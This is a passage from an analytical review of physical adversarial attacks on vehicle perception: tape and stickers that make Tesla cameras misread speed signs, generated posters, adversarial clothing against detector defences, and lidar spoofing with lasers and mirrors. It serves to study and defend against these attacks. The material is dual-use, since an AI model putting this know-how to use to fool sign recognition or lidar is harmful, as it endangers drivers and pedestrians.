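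McAfee's post describes no screening on this scale. Colleagues provided a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, and the researchers tested the cars' cameras on a speed sign with stickers like those used in the laboratory. According to the post, the attack worked almost immediately and was highly reproducible.

### On the test track and in the Tesla

The Harman team placed clean and altered printed signs around a closed track in the Negev desert near Beersheba, Israel. They drove a production car around it for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. They varied the car's position in the lane, and the light changed over several hours of daytime driving. They recorded the sign-recognition system's output from the data bus, the internal network that carries messages between a car's electronic units. They had no access to the images the system used, so they also filmed the drive with a dashboard camera.

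The car reacted to altered signs in four ways. It read the original speed, it read the speed the team had aimed for, it ignored the sign, or its sign recognition froze for about a minute. The team counted an attack as successful if the car read the speed they had aimed for or if its sign recognition froze. They could not explain the freezes, and a different scoring rule would have changed their result.

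About 40% of the printed signs worked, and those that did had the same effect in almost every lap. When a sign fools a system at different speeds and in different light, the cause is more stable than a momentary error. But the signs had already survived two rounds of selection, so the 40% greatly overstates the chance that a newly computed pattern would work. The figure is also rough. If the team had printed 20 signs and 8 had worked, the true rate for signs chosen this way could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

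The best figures for McAfee's car come from the test matrix that the company published with its post. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) reports that the team tested a Model X 125 times over four days with various arrangements of stickers. The team used a single strip of tape in 43 of these tests, and the camera read 85 in 25 of them, or 58%. Allowing for chance, that is consistent with a true rate between about 43% and 72%. The real uncertainty is larger, because tests of one car over four days are not independent. A McAfee spokesperson told The Register that the misreading was not quite 100% reliable with the car in motion, which suggests a higher rate than 58%.

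McAfee's 58% is the share of tests in which one alteration worked, while Harman's 40% is the share of alterations that worked, nearly all of them on almost every lap. An attacker could therefore discard Harman's failed signs and keep a set that worked nearly every time, but with McAfee's tape, many passing cars of the vulnerable type would still read the sign correctly.

McAfee's researchers first established the error, then looked into how it could affect the car. They found a forum where Tesla owners disagreed about whether the cruise control could take its speed from road signs. Tesla's release notes supported those who thought it could. A driver could set the cruise control to the speed determined by Speed Assist, a feature introduced in 2014. Mark Bereza, another McAfee researcher, owned a Tesla with both features, and the team tried them in his car.

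McAfee's video shows the car rolling slowly while its display gives the speed limit as 85 mph, according to Stumpf (2020) in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*. The driver then switches on the cruise control, and the car accelerates until the driver brakes at about 50 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* gives the impression that both models gained 50 mph in testing, but the figure is presumably the difference between 35 and 85. McAfee's post describes only a car that was accelerating toward 85 mph when the driver stopped it.

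The acceleration also depended on how the driver used the car. McAfee says it seemed possible only with the first version of the cruise control, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever to engage it. Beene (2020) likewise reports in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that the trick needed a certain sequence of steps. Povolny told a reporter quoted in Ratchet+Wrench's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020) that because the system was closed, his team could not say why the order was essential.

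The hardware was old as well. Tesla fitted the camera, with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, between September 2014 and October 2016, and Stumpf estimated in 2020 that there were perhaps 50,000 vulnerable Teslas. Other manufacturers used the same chip, but he found no sign that anyone had tried the tape on their cars. The Register says the EyeQ3 is in over 40 million vehicles, while McAfee gives that number for Mobileye's camera system without limiting it to one chip.

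McAfee briefly tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not seem to make the error, but the test could have missed frequent misreadings. Even ten passes without a misreading would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The team had also developed the alteration by trial on the older camera, so its failure on the new one is weak evidence about alterations designed for the new one.

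### From four stickers to one strip

After the first success in the Teslas, McAfee's researchers removed stickers to find out how few they needed. They went from four stickers to a single piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, on the 3, and the display kept showing the wrong limit.

Removing parts of an alteration can reveal which ones cause the misclassification. In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, "35" led by 0.5. Suppose an attacker darkens pixel 1 by 0.3 and changes each of the others by 0.1 in the most damaging direction. The four changes reduce the lead by 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 1.0, so "85" wins. The first change alone is enough, while the other three together reduce the lead by only 0.4. Testing only the complete pattern would not show that those three were unnecessary.

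A thorough test would remove the stickers in more than one order. Four stickers can form 15 combinations of one or more, and removing them one by one tests only four of those. The effects of real stickers may not simply add up, so a sticker that does nothing by itself may be essential when combined with another.

McAfee's researchers reduced the four stickers to a single strip of tape by experimenting on the Tesla, which weakens the case that the tape was an optimised attack. According to the post, the stickers were in the only places that could confuse the webcam classifier. If that is right, the strip alone would not have fooled that surrogate model, so its success on the Tesla is not an example of transfer.

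In the laboratory tests that McAfee illustrates, a 35 was misread as a 45, but the Model X's camera read it as an 85 with either the stickers or the tape. This error also suggests a simpler explanation, since lengthening one stroke of a 3 makes it look slightly more like an 8. A person could think of this change without computing a gradient, and the researchers in Zagreb caused similar errors with black paper that they placed by eye.

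Computed stickers led McAfee's team to try tape. Removing the stickers while watching the car's display was itself a search that used the car's output. Without the laboratory work, they might have tried many useless placements first or never tried tape at all. The strip of tape also counts as an adversarial example, because the definition doesn't require the change to be calculated.

McAfee's designed attack most likely led it to an ordinary weakness in telling a 3 from an 8. If so, the four-sticker test is still the better evidence that laboratory attacks transfer to a closed camera, although those stickers may have worked only because one of them touched the same weak spot. Showing the Tesla a sign with four randomly placed stickers of the same size would have helped settle this, but the post describes random placement only for the webcam classifier.

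An ordinary weakness may be just as dangerous. If the camera simply confuses a 3 with an 8, Jalopnik's point that rust or vandals could cause the same error is more persuasive, and a prankster wouldn't need a laboratory. Such a weakness is probably easier to fix, though, since the manufacturer can add damaged 3s to the training data. It also makes Mobileye's reply that people could misread the sign too a little less far-fetched, because people sometimes confuse the two digits from a distance, although Jalopnik thought no sober person would misread this one.

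Harman's signs are better evidence for a designed attack. Each carried a pattern computed to produce a particular target speed, and the targets included 30, 50, 60, 80 and 120 km/h. If a damaged sign produced one of the seven wrong speeds at random, it would match its target about one time in seven. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if several signs matched their targets lap after lap. The one-in-seven figure is imperfect because a system will more often confuse speeds that look alike. The 40% also includes signs that froze the system, and a freeze is unrelated to the target.

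### The controls that such a test needs

The table compares how far the McAfee and Harman studies ruled out other causes. The McAfee entries are based on McAfee's post and press reports, and the Harman entries on Harman's paper.

| Control | Other explanation it tests | McAfee | Harman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs | The system misreads this type of sign anyway | Reported for the webcam classifier | On the screen and on the track |
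| Random alterations of equal area | Any damage of this size would do the same | Reported for the webcam classifier | None described |
| Removing one element at a time | Only part of the alteration matters | On the car, from four stickers to one strip | None described |
| Varied light and speed | The effect depends on one lucky view | Tests over four days | 30–70 km/h, several hours of daylight |
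| Record of the system's output | The tester misjudged the result | Dashboard display, filmed | Data bus, plus a dashboard camera |

Without tests on clean signs, a study can overstate or understate an attack's effect. If the Tesla's camera had missed clean 35 mph signs on a tenth of all passes, it would be fair to compare the 25 misreadings with about 39 passes rather than 43, which gives 65% instead of 58%. If it had sometimes read a clean 35 as 85, the 58% would be too high. Testing a genuine 85 sign also shows how the system behaves when it reads that number correctly, including how long it displays the number.

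McAfee could have tested random alterations on the Tesla by putting the two-inch strip in 43 random positions. If none had caused a misreading, the average error from random strips would probably be below 7%, and the contrast with 58% would show that position mattered on the car as well. For Harman's signs, the equivalent is a random grey pattern of the same strength and coarseness, because a finer pattern would blur away with distance and make the designed one look more effective than it was. This control is particularly important for patterns that could pass for sun damage, since real sun damage might have the same effect.

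Light, speed and distance are harder to handle, since a researcher can vary them together or one at a time. The Harman team let several change from lap to lap, which is a good way to show that an effect is robust, but when a sign fails, nobody can tell whether the speed or the light was responsible. *MobilBye* (2019), a study from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, was more systematic. It projected fake traffic signs for a commercial Mobileye unit to read and examined how the sign's colour, shape and diameter, the projection speed and the surrounding light affected the result.

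Researchers need to make enough passes under each combination of conditions to measure occasional misreadings. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, ran three trials per condition when it tested the automatic emergency braking of a 2015 Tesla Model S and a Mercedes on a track. Three trials may be enough to see whether a brake works at all, but they are too few to measure an error that happens only occasionally. If a sign fools a car on 20% of passes, researchers will see no error about half the time with three passes, and about 11% of the time with ten.

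One pass can also affect the next, because some cars keep displaying the last limit they read. If a car still shows 85 from the previous pass and then misses the taped sign, a tester watching the dashboard would record a second misreading. Clearing the old reading before each pass prevents this. Mixing clean and altered signs in random order also helps, because any effect of the sun's position or a dirty windscreen then affects both. Deciding in advance what counts as a misreading, and reporting every pass, prevents a tester from leaving out the passes that went wrong.

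All of this should be done on a closed site. On a public road, strangers' cars would also read a taped sign, and the drivers would not know they were part of an experiment. Harman used a dedicated test range. Information Age's *Hacking a Tesla is child's play* reports that McAfee's team took their colleague's car to a test track. But a closed site may make an attack look stronger than it would be on an ordinary road. A car that compares its camera's reading with a stored map may have no speed limit on record for a private track, in which case it cannot check the sign against the map.

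## From a misread sign to a wrong action, and what prevents it

A camera that takes 20 frames a second records about 75 pictures of a sign while a car covers the last 50 metres at 30 mph. Misreading one of those pictures does no harm by itself. The error must pass through several later steps before the car or its driver acts on it, and each step can discard the error or make it persist.

### From the frame to the driver

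The detector's threshold removes many weak false readings, but it also removes a real sign if an attacker has pushed the score low enough.

A tracker then links the boxes that show the same object in successive frames. It predicts where the sign will be in the next frame and looks for a matching box there. It can ignore a false sign that appears in a single frame, and it can keep track of a real sign when the detector briefly misses it, typically for less than three seconds. If the tracker has assigned a wrong number to the sign, it may keep that number too. Some cars store a sign until they have driven past it, which preserves both correct and wrong readings.

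The car can check the camera's reading against a stored map or another sensor. A map that gives the limit as 35 is a good reason to reject a reading of 85. But if road works have lowered the limit to 20, the camera's reading of 20 is correct even though the map still gives 35, so the designer has to decide which source takes priority.

The effect of a misread sign depends on how the car uses the reading. If the car only displays the speed limit on the dashboard, an error changes nothing until the driver acts on it. The Tesla that McAfee tested could use the reading to set its cruise control. Even then, a manufacturer could keep the error from changing the car's speed, for example by having the car ask the driver to confirm any sudden jump in the limit.

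The driver is the last check but needs time to react, and a car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared gains about 9 mph in two seconds. If the car misses a stop sign, an attentive driver can still see it, but a driver who has come to rely on the car may not be looking.

A tracker alone can make up for many detection errors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs altered by three published methods. They filmed the signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. Then they fed those rates into a driving simulator, where a car with a tracker, a route planner and speed control approached a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The best attack had made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames, yet the simulated car never crossed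 the stop line. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one typical case, the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was following the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% is misleading even as a measure of the model alone. It is an unweighted average over nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres that detector never found an unaltered stop sign either. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives 66.4%, so the alteration added only 4.8 percentage points.

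The simulator also determined at random, in each frame, whether the detector missed the sign. A tracker can easily fill in scattered misses, but a real alteration might hide the sign for many frames in a row. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance and the sizes at which signs actually appear in camera images, violations rose by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since the rate had been zero).

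A stop-sign test can also have more than two outcomes, since a car that brakes late may stop but still block the junction. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of AI security in autonomous driving, measures how often the car stops, how often it crosses the stop line and how far past it the car goes.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Largely the same team later tested commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they named five models without saying which four they had tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, giving five combinations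 of car and sign.

The team chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: RP2 (by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. In the original set-ups, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed almost exactly as published, and SIB did better, scoring 84.5% compared with the published 60.5%.

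The team designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph signs. They tested five pairs of car and sign with six alterations each, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with the car starting about 50 metres from the sign and driving at 5 mph. The cars recognised the untouched signs every time.

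An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it. For a stop sign, that meant before the car passed it. For a speed limit sign, it meant as the car passed, because all three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only when they were halfway past the sign.

| Attack | Success on other research models, from the original papers | Combinations that worked on the cars |
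|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30, or 6.67% |

The other 28 combinations had no effect in any run, though three runs of each are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. Both successes were on the stop-sign function of the one car that read both types of sign, and each worked in all three runs. None of the attacks tested on that car's speed-limit function worked.

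Success on research models was a poor predictor of success on the four cars. RP2 had the worst record on research models but succeeded completely against one car. FTE had the best record, including a success against an unnamed commercial car in its own paper, but failed against all four.

The 51.6% and 6.67% figures are not directly comparable because they count different things. The 51.6% is mostly a share of video frames in which a model missed the sign, while the 6.67% is a share of drives in which a whole product failed to display it. A product can therefore score much lower even if its camera model is no better.

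Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by the five brands on their list. They tested only one model from each of four of them, and a brand may use different cameras in different models.

### A memory for signs

While looking for the reason for so many failures, the researchers found that three of the four cars had what they call spatial memorisation. Once such a car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it has driven past, however long that takes.

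They showed this with a parked car. Someone held up a real sign at the roadside for one or three seconds and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, the driver drove past the spot where the sign had been. The three cars always behaved as if the sign were still there. The two that read only speed limits displayed the new limit as they passed the empty spot. The fourth car, which read only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory in any of the trials.

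Such a memory makes sense for a driver, since a lorry may block the view of a sign just before the car reaches it. An attack that makes a false sign appear therefore has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work the whole way, because one second of clear detection is enough for the car to store the sign.

The arithmetic is short. Divide the approach into m equal segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign that it detects, and let x be the chance that the attack succeeds in any one segment. Hiding has to succeed in every segment, so its chance is x multiplied by itself m times:

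hiding succeeds with probability x^m

Appearing fails only if it fails in every segment, which has a probability of (1 − x)^m, so:

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m

With five segments and x = 0.5, a hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5^5, or 3.1%, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

| Success in each segment | Segments | Hiding | Appearing |
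|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 5 | 59% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% | almost 100% |

In practice the success rate changes with distance, so Wang and colleagues use a more general version. They measure the success rates f₁ to fₙ in n equal distance ranges that together cover d metres. If v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign, each range contains k = d / (n × v × t) memory segments:

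hiding = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁)^k × (1 − f₂)^k × … × (1 − fₙ)^k

The SIB attack was tested on the model it was designed for, in successive 5-metre distance ranges. From nearest to furthest, it hid a stop sign in 84.6%, 56.6%, 82.0%, 99.2%, 100% and 100% of frames, an average of 87.1%. At 30 mph, if the car needs one second to store a sign, k is 0.37 and the system-level result is about 70%. The result falls to 50% if the car needs half a second, and to 0.1% if it needs only a single frame of 0.05 seconds. The published system-level figure of 45.1% is an average over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second and three speeds. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows the true storage time, and the tests showed only that one second is enough.

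Even so, the new measure changes the ranking of attacks. When success was counted by frames, SIB's hiding attack beat its appearing attack, both on its own model and on six others. By the new measure, the hiding attack succeeded 45.1% of the time on its own model and 12.4% on the others, while the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% and 64.2% of the time. Refinements can also matter less by this measure. Nesting a smaller pattern inside a larger one, which was meant to make an appearing attack work both near and far, raised its frame-level success by 22 percentage points but its system-level success only from 98.2% to 100%.

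Neither formula fits McAfee's tape, which made the camera misread a sign without hiding it. The outcome would depend on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps the first reading, only the furthest segment counts, and if later readings replace earlier ones, only the nearest segment counts for a speed limit. Either way, the chance of success is the x of a single segment. Wang and colleagues raise this question but leave it to later work.

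### Does the memory explain the failures?

The researchers call spatial memorisation a potential major factor in the failed attacks, but their results give only weak support for this. The one car without the memory resisted all six altered stop signs, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Four cars are too few to conclude that the memory doesn't help. The scoring rule also makes the comparison harder, because a car without the memory might need to display a stop sign only briefly for the attack to count as a failure. Still, the memory can't have protected a car that didn't have it. The simpler explanation is that patterns designed on YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN did not transfer to whatever model that car uses.

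The formulas also assume that the segments are independent, but the same pattern faces the same camera in the same light throughout. If success in one segment makes success in the next more likely, the chance of hiding lies between x^m and x. For x = 0.5 and five segments, the chance of hiding is between 3.1% and 50%, and the chance of appearing is between 50% and 96.9%. The car tests hint at strong dependence, since every combination worked either three times or never. This suggests that the result depended mainly on the match between an alteration and a camera, and little on chance in each pass.

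The low speed also made the rooftop tests harder for a hiding attack than an ordinary road would be. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the camera has about six times as long to detect the sign. Suppose that an attack succeeds in 90% of one-second segments. According to the formula, it hides the sign on 68% of approaches at 30 mph but on only 9% at 5 mph. Driving slowly was the safe choice on a rooftop, but some of the 28 failures might have been successes at normal speed, and the two successes are more impressive than they look.

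Researchers could test the explanation by repeating the parked-car experiment with the altered signs. They would show an altered sign for one second from a single distance, hide it, drive past the spot and see whether the car had stored it. Repeating this at each distance would give the success rates for the car's actual system. If those rates, multiplied together, matched the result of a complete drive, the formula would be right for that car.

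### Signs that aren't there

The formulas predict that appearing attacks should do much better on real cars, and a later test supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or logos but a detector takes for a road sign. Two of the researchers had also worked on the NDSS study. They printed the pictures as posters 60 cm wide and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each scenario, with the poster either ahead or off to the side. The posters were meant to make one car detect a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" sign. After each pass, they drove away and made sure the car's memory was clear. Overall, the attack succeeded in 97% of the passes.

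That is far from 6.67%, but the memory may not explain the difference. The new posters differ from the older attacks in method, sign and target. In the team's own videos, the speed-limit posters fooled the detector they were designed on in at least 96.6% of frames, even at night, so a memory could add little to their success.

Most people did not think the posters looked like road signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the picture showed a real sign. Only 41% thought that it was likely to appear in daily life, so the posters were also noticeable.

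Making a car display a false sign is also easier than making it act on one. Ma and colleagues simulated a car's response to false stop signs, with ten runs per attack. The car stopped in every run with the new pattern and in none with the three older ones. In outdoor tests, a detector recognised one of the older patterns, from SIB, only from about 15 metres away, which would be too late for a car to react. An appearing attack therefore needs only one good segment to put a false sign on a dashboard, but that segment has to come early enough to make a car brake.

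### Training on attacked pictures

Fewer researchers work on protections than on attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Among the papers from the leading computer vision conferences, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR and 10 to 1 at ICCV. The counts depend on which reviews he picked, since a review of one type of attack cites many attack papers. More usefully, he points out that an attack paper needs only one case that works, while a defence has to hold against every attacker who tries. He also notes that companies may protect their products without publishing how, so carmakers could have defences that outsiders have never tested.

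The standard way to strengthen a model is adversarial training. In each round of training, a program computes the most damaging change it can find for the current model and then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway:

min over weights of the average, over training pictures, of [ max over |d| ≤ e of loss(f(x + d), y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem from the small-change rule, and the outer part is the defender's reply to it.

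A fair test of any defence has to include an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the alteration against the defended model. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters in a physical test. The researchers printed shirts and trousers with patterns computed to hide the wearer from a person detector. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera, and the researchers counted the frames in which the detector, Faster R-CNN, failed to find the wearer. They tested nine defences, including adversarial training.

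The team designed one outfit using only the undefended detector. They designed another using three versions of the detector at once: one undefended, one with adversarial training, and one with a filter called FNC, which limits unusually strong signals inside the network. The table shows how often each outfit hid its wearer.

| Defence | Outfit that ignored the defences | Outfit designed on three versions |
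|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD, which filters unusually busy areas | 25% | 70% |
| LGS, which dampens sharp local contrast | 28% | 83% |
| UDF, which adds a protective frame to the picture | 73% | 81% |
| Jedi, which finds busy areas and repaints them | 79% | 88% |
| APE, which finds and limits unusual signals | 92% | 95% |
| FNC | 95% | 98% |
| SAC and NAPGuard, which look for patches | 96% | 96% |

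Another outfit, designed against the adversarially trained detector, hid its wearer from that detector in 76.56% of frames. Someone who tested only the first outfit would have wrongly concluded that adversarial training nearly solves the problem. The new outfit was less effective against the undefended detector, fooling it 67.97% of the time, compared with 96.09% for the outfit designed against that detector.

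The second outfit also did well against defences that its designers had left out of the calculation, such as LGS and IDBD, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which defence a product uses. For SAC and NAPGuard, the figures match those for the undefended detector to two decimal places, presumably because these two programs never recognised the clothes as a patch and so left the picture unchanged.

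This is a severe test because the patterns cover most of a body, a much larger change than a strip of tape on a sign, and the designers had full knowledge of the detector and two of its defences. The frames show two people in the same clothes, so they are not independent trials. In a digital experiment on FNC, Zhang and colleagues found that the filter helped against patches of the usual size, but not against an adaptive patch one and a half times as long on each side.

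The adversarial training also used a different kind of attack from the clothes. It changed each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is surprising that the model resisted any adversarial clothes. *PBCAT* (2025) includes patches in the training of object detectors, which is closer to what a physical attacker would use.

### Cleaning the picture

McAfee's 2020 list of protections includes distillation, feature squeezing, added noise and the use of several classifiers, but not adversarial training by name. McAfee says every method has pros and cons.

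Distillation trains a second network on the confidence scores of a first one. The second network's confidence then barely responds to small changes in the picture, so the gradient an attacker would follow is almost zero. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner instead used the scores before the last rescaling step, where the gradient was still usable, and fooled distilled networks as reliably as ordinary ones.

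Feature squeezing removes detail that a viewer doesn't need, by reducing the number of colour levels in a picture or blurring it. A large difference between the model's answers before and after squeezing is a sign of an attack. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues included the squeezing step when calculating their attack and found small changes to the picture that still worked after squeezing. Both defences had therefore failed against adaptive attackers years before McAfee listed them.

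Squeezing has an extra weakness against physical attacks. A pattern that works outdoors has already survived printing, distance and a camera, so a little more blur may not stop it. Ma and colleagues tested five such filters on their generated pictures. At high strength, every filter except the one that reduces colour levels stopped some of the attacks. Others still worked, even though the team describes no attempt to design the pictures to evade the filters.

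The researchers also tried programs that look for a suspicious patch and remove it. The attack still succeeded 83% of the time with NAPGuard, 58% with SAC and 44% with NutNet. Although NutNet stopped the most attacks, the detector found only 4% of real signs when using it, compared with 97% when using NAPGuard. Any test of a defence needs to measure how many real signs the detector still finds, because a detector that found no signs at all would also never report a false one.

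*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defenses on 540 phone photographs of printed patches, and both NAPGuard and LGS effectively removed the patch. Another program, PAD, did well on digital images but worse on the photographs, because it tended to mistake people for patches. Across the studies, NAPGuard removed ordinary printed patches but did little against posters that resemble street art and nothing against clothes. The posters and clothes were not designed to defeat NAPGuard, so an attacker who did target it could expect to do at least as well.

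### Defences with a guarantee

Some defences come with a proof that no attack can defeat them as long as certain assumptions hold. One such defence covers parts of the picture. The proof assumes that the attacker's sticker fits inside a square of known size. The software makes many copies of the picture, each with a blank square in a different place, so that at least one square completely covers the sticker, wherever it is. The model reads every copy, and the car accepts the answer only if all the readings match.

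The sticker has no effect in the copy where the square covers it. If the model can still read the sign in that copy, it gives the right answer, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one. At most, the sticker can make them disagree.

The condition is hard to meet for a speed limit sign. If a blank square covers the 3 of a 35, only a 5 is left, so the copies will give different readings even when nobody has tampered with the sign. A stop sign can lose a corner and still be readable because it has a distinctive shape, a colour and four letters. Conflicting readings also leave the car without a result, which is enough for a hiding attack to succeed.

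The proof doesn't cover an attacker who breaks the assumption with a larger sticker or with several small ones far apart, like the four that McAfee started with. It also doesn't help against a poster that is itself the false sign, because there is no genuine sign underneath. Zhang cites a review of such methods and adds that guarantees that are meaningful for small models often don't carry over well to larger, more realistic ones.

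### Agreement with a map or another sensor

A second model that reads the same picture is a weak check, because a pattern that fools one model can also fool another. A map avoids this problem, because tape on a sign does not change the map. Another sensor can help against only some attacks. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, could show that there is no board where the camera records a projected sign, but it would confirm a printed poster, which is a real board.

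The designer also has to decide what the car does when its camera and map give different speed limits. Using the lower limit would defeat tape that makes a 35 sign read as 85, but a poster that the camera reads as 5 km/h would still slow the car. If the car only informs its driver, showing no limit is safer, but this would be annoying if the map is often out of date.

It is unclear how many cars on sale make such a comparison. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 leading brands with sign recognition, and 12 of the brands mentioned only a camera. This is weak evidence, because manuals leave a lot out. The rooftop tests don't settle the question either, because no map could have contained those temporary signs.

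Where a car does store signs, a partial defence protects far better against hiding attacks than against appearing attacks. Suppose a defence cuts an attacker's success rate in each of five segments from 90% to 50%. By the formulas above, the overall success rate for hiding falls from 59% to 3.1%, because the defence has to work in only one segment for the car to store the real sign. The rate for appearing falls only from almost 100% to 96.9%, because the car stores the false sign if the defence fails in any segment.

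## Other sensors, robots and models that read text

A lidar can check a camera's output, but researchers have attacked lidars too. Besides road-sign recognition, they have also attacked cameras that detect people or faces, models that combine pictures with language, and robots whose model chooses each movement. The method depends on the target. Attacking a lidar doesn't require printing anything, and putting misleading words in front of a model that can read may require no computing.

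### Lidar at road speed

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explains that a lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a reflection that arrives after 133 nanoseconds has travelled 40 metres there and back, and the lidar records a point 20 metres away. The points from all directions form a point cloud, which a detector searches for the shapes of objects such as cars and people.

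An attacker can fire laser pulses at the sensor. A false pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds before the true reflection puts a point 10 metres too close, and enough such points look like an obstacle (an appearing attack). Many pulses together can mask the true reflections, so that a real object leaves few points or none (a hiding attack).

In earlier physical tests, researchers attacked lidars from at most 15 metres away, and the lidars were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that tracks an approaching car and aims at its lidar from up to 110 metres away. On a private road, a person drove a car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian who stood beside the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds and measured how often a detector missed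 the pedestrian.

The researchers tested attacks that hide objects from two recent lidars. One had pulse fingerprinting, which makes the lidar accept only reflections whose pulses have the right spacing. Manufacturers introduced it to stop lidars from interfering with each other. The table shows how often objects were missed. The figures without an attack are calculated from the published detection rates.

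| Distance to the pedestrian | First lidar, no attack | First lidar, attacked at 60 km/h | Lidar with fingerprinting, no attack | Lidar with fingerprinting, attacked at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
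| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The attack on the first lidar clearly worked at almost every distance. On the lidar with fingerprinting, it worked well beyond 40 metres but made no visible difference between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack. Sato and colleagues say the attack weakened at close range because their device sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's pulses. The two lidars also used different detectors, so fingerprinting can't explain the whole difference in results.

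According to the team, a car needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h. Half a second of reaction time adds about 8 metres, so a pedestrian who stays hidden until the car is 20 metres away is in danger. With the second lidar, the car might still have time. A lidar that scans ten times a second makes about six scans while the car is between 40 and 30 metres away, and has a 43% chance (0.87^6) of missing the pedestrian in all of them, compared with about 1% without an attack. These are rough estimates, because they assume that misses are independent and that one detection is enough to start braking.

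In the road-speed test, the appearing attack, which makes a lidar detect objects that aren't there, worked on an older lidar with a predictable scan. It added an average of about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 metres from a false wall. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats this attack. The test measured only the added points, so the claim that a self-driving car would have to brake hard is an inference.

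The team tested a lidar at road speed, but a complete driving system only at 15 km/h or less. For the complete system, they used a small development vehicle controlled by Autoware, open-source self-driving software. In one test, the vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable car. It stopped 7 metres short without an attack, but ran into the car under the hiding attack. In another, it drove at up to 15 km/h towards a false wall and stayed stopped in front of it for as long as the attack lasted. Sato and colleagues say on their project page that they chose the lower speed to avoid damaging the facilities.

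Autoware found the inflatable car by grouping nearby lidar points, which doesn't require a trained model. If an attack removes those points, any detection method has little data for finding the object. A hiding attack on a lidar can therefore succeed without exploiting a weakness in machine learning.

An object missing from the point cloud doesn't always lead to a crash either. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the error leads to a collision if the car gives the lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack hides the object almost continuously at close range.

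*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes controlled outdoor experiments that attacked lidar with flat mirrors instead of a laser. Lidar software assumes that light travels out and back in a straight line, so it places whatever a mirror reflects behind the mirror. A mirror can also send the light elsewhere, so that the sensor gets no return from the object it covers. The study reports that these errors disrupted object detection in Autoware and led to hazardous driving. A polished shop front could cause similar errors by accident, so a test of this kind needs ordinary reflective surfaces as a control.

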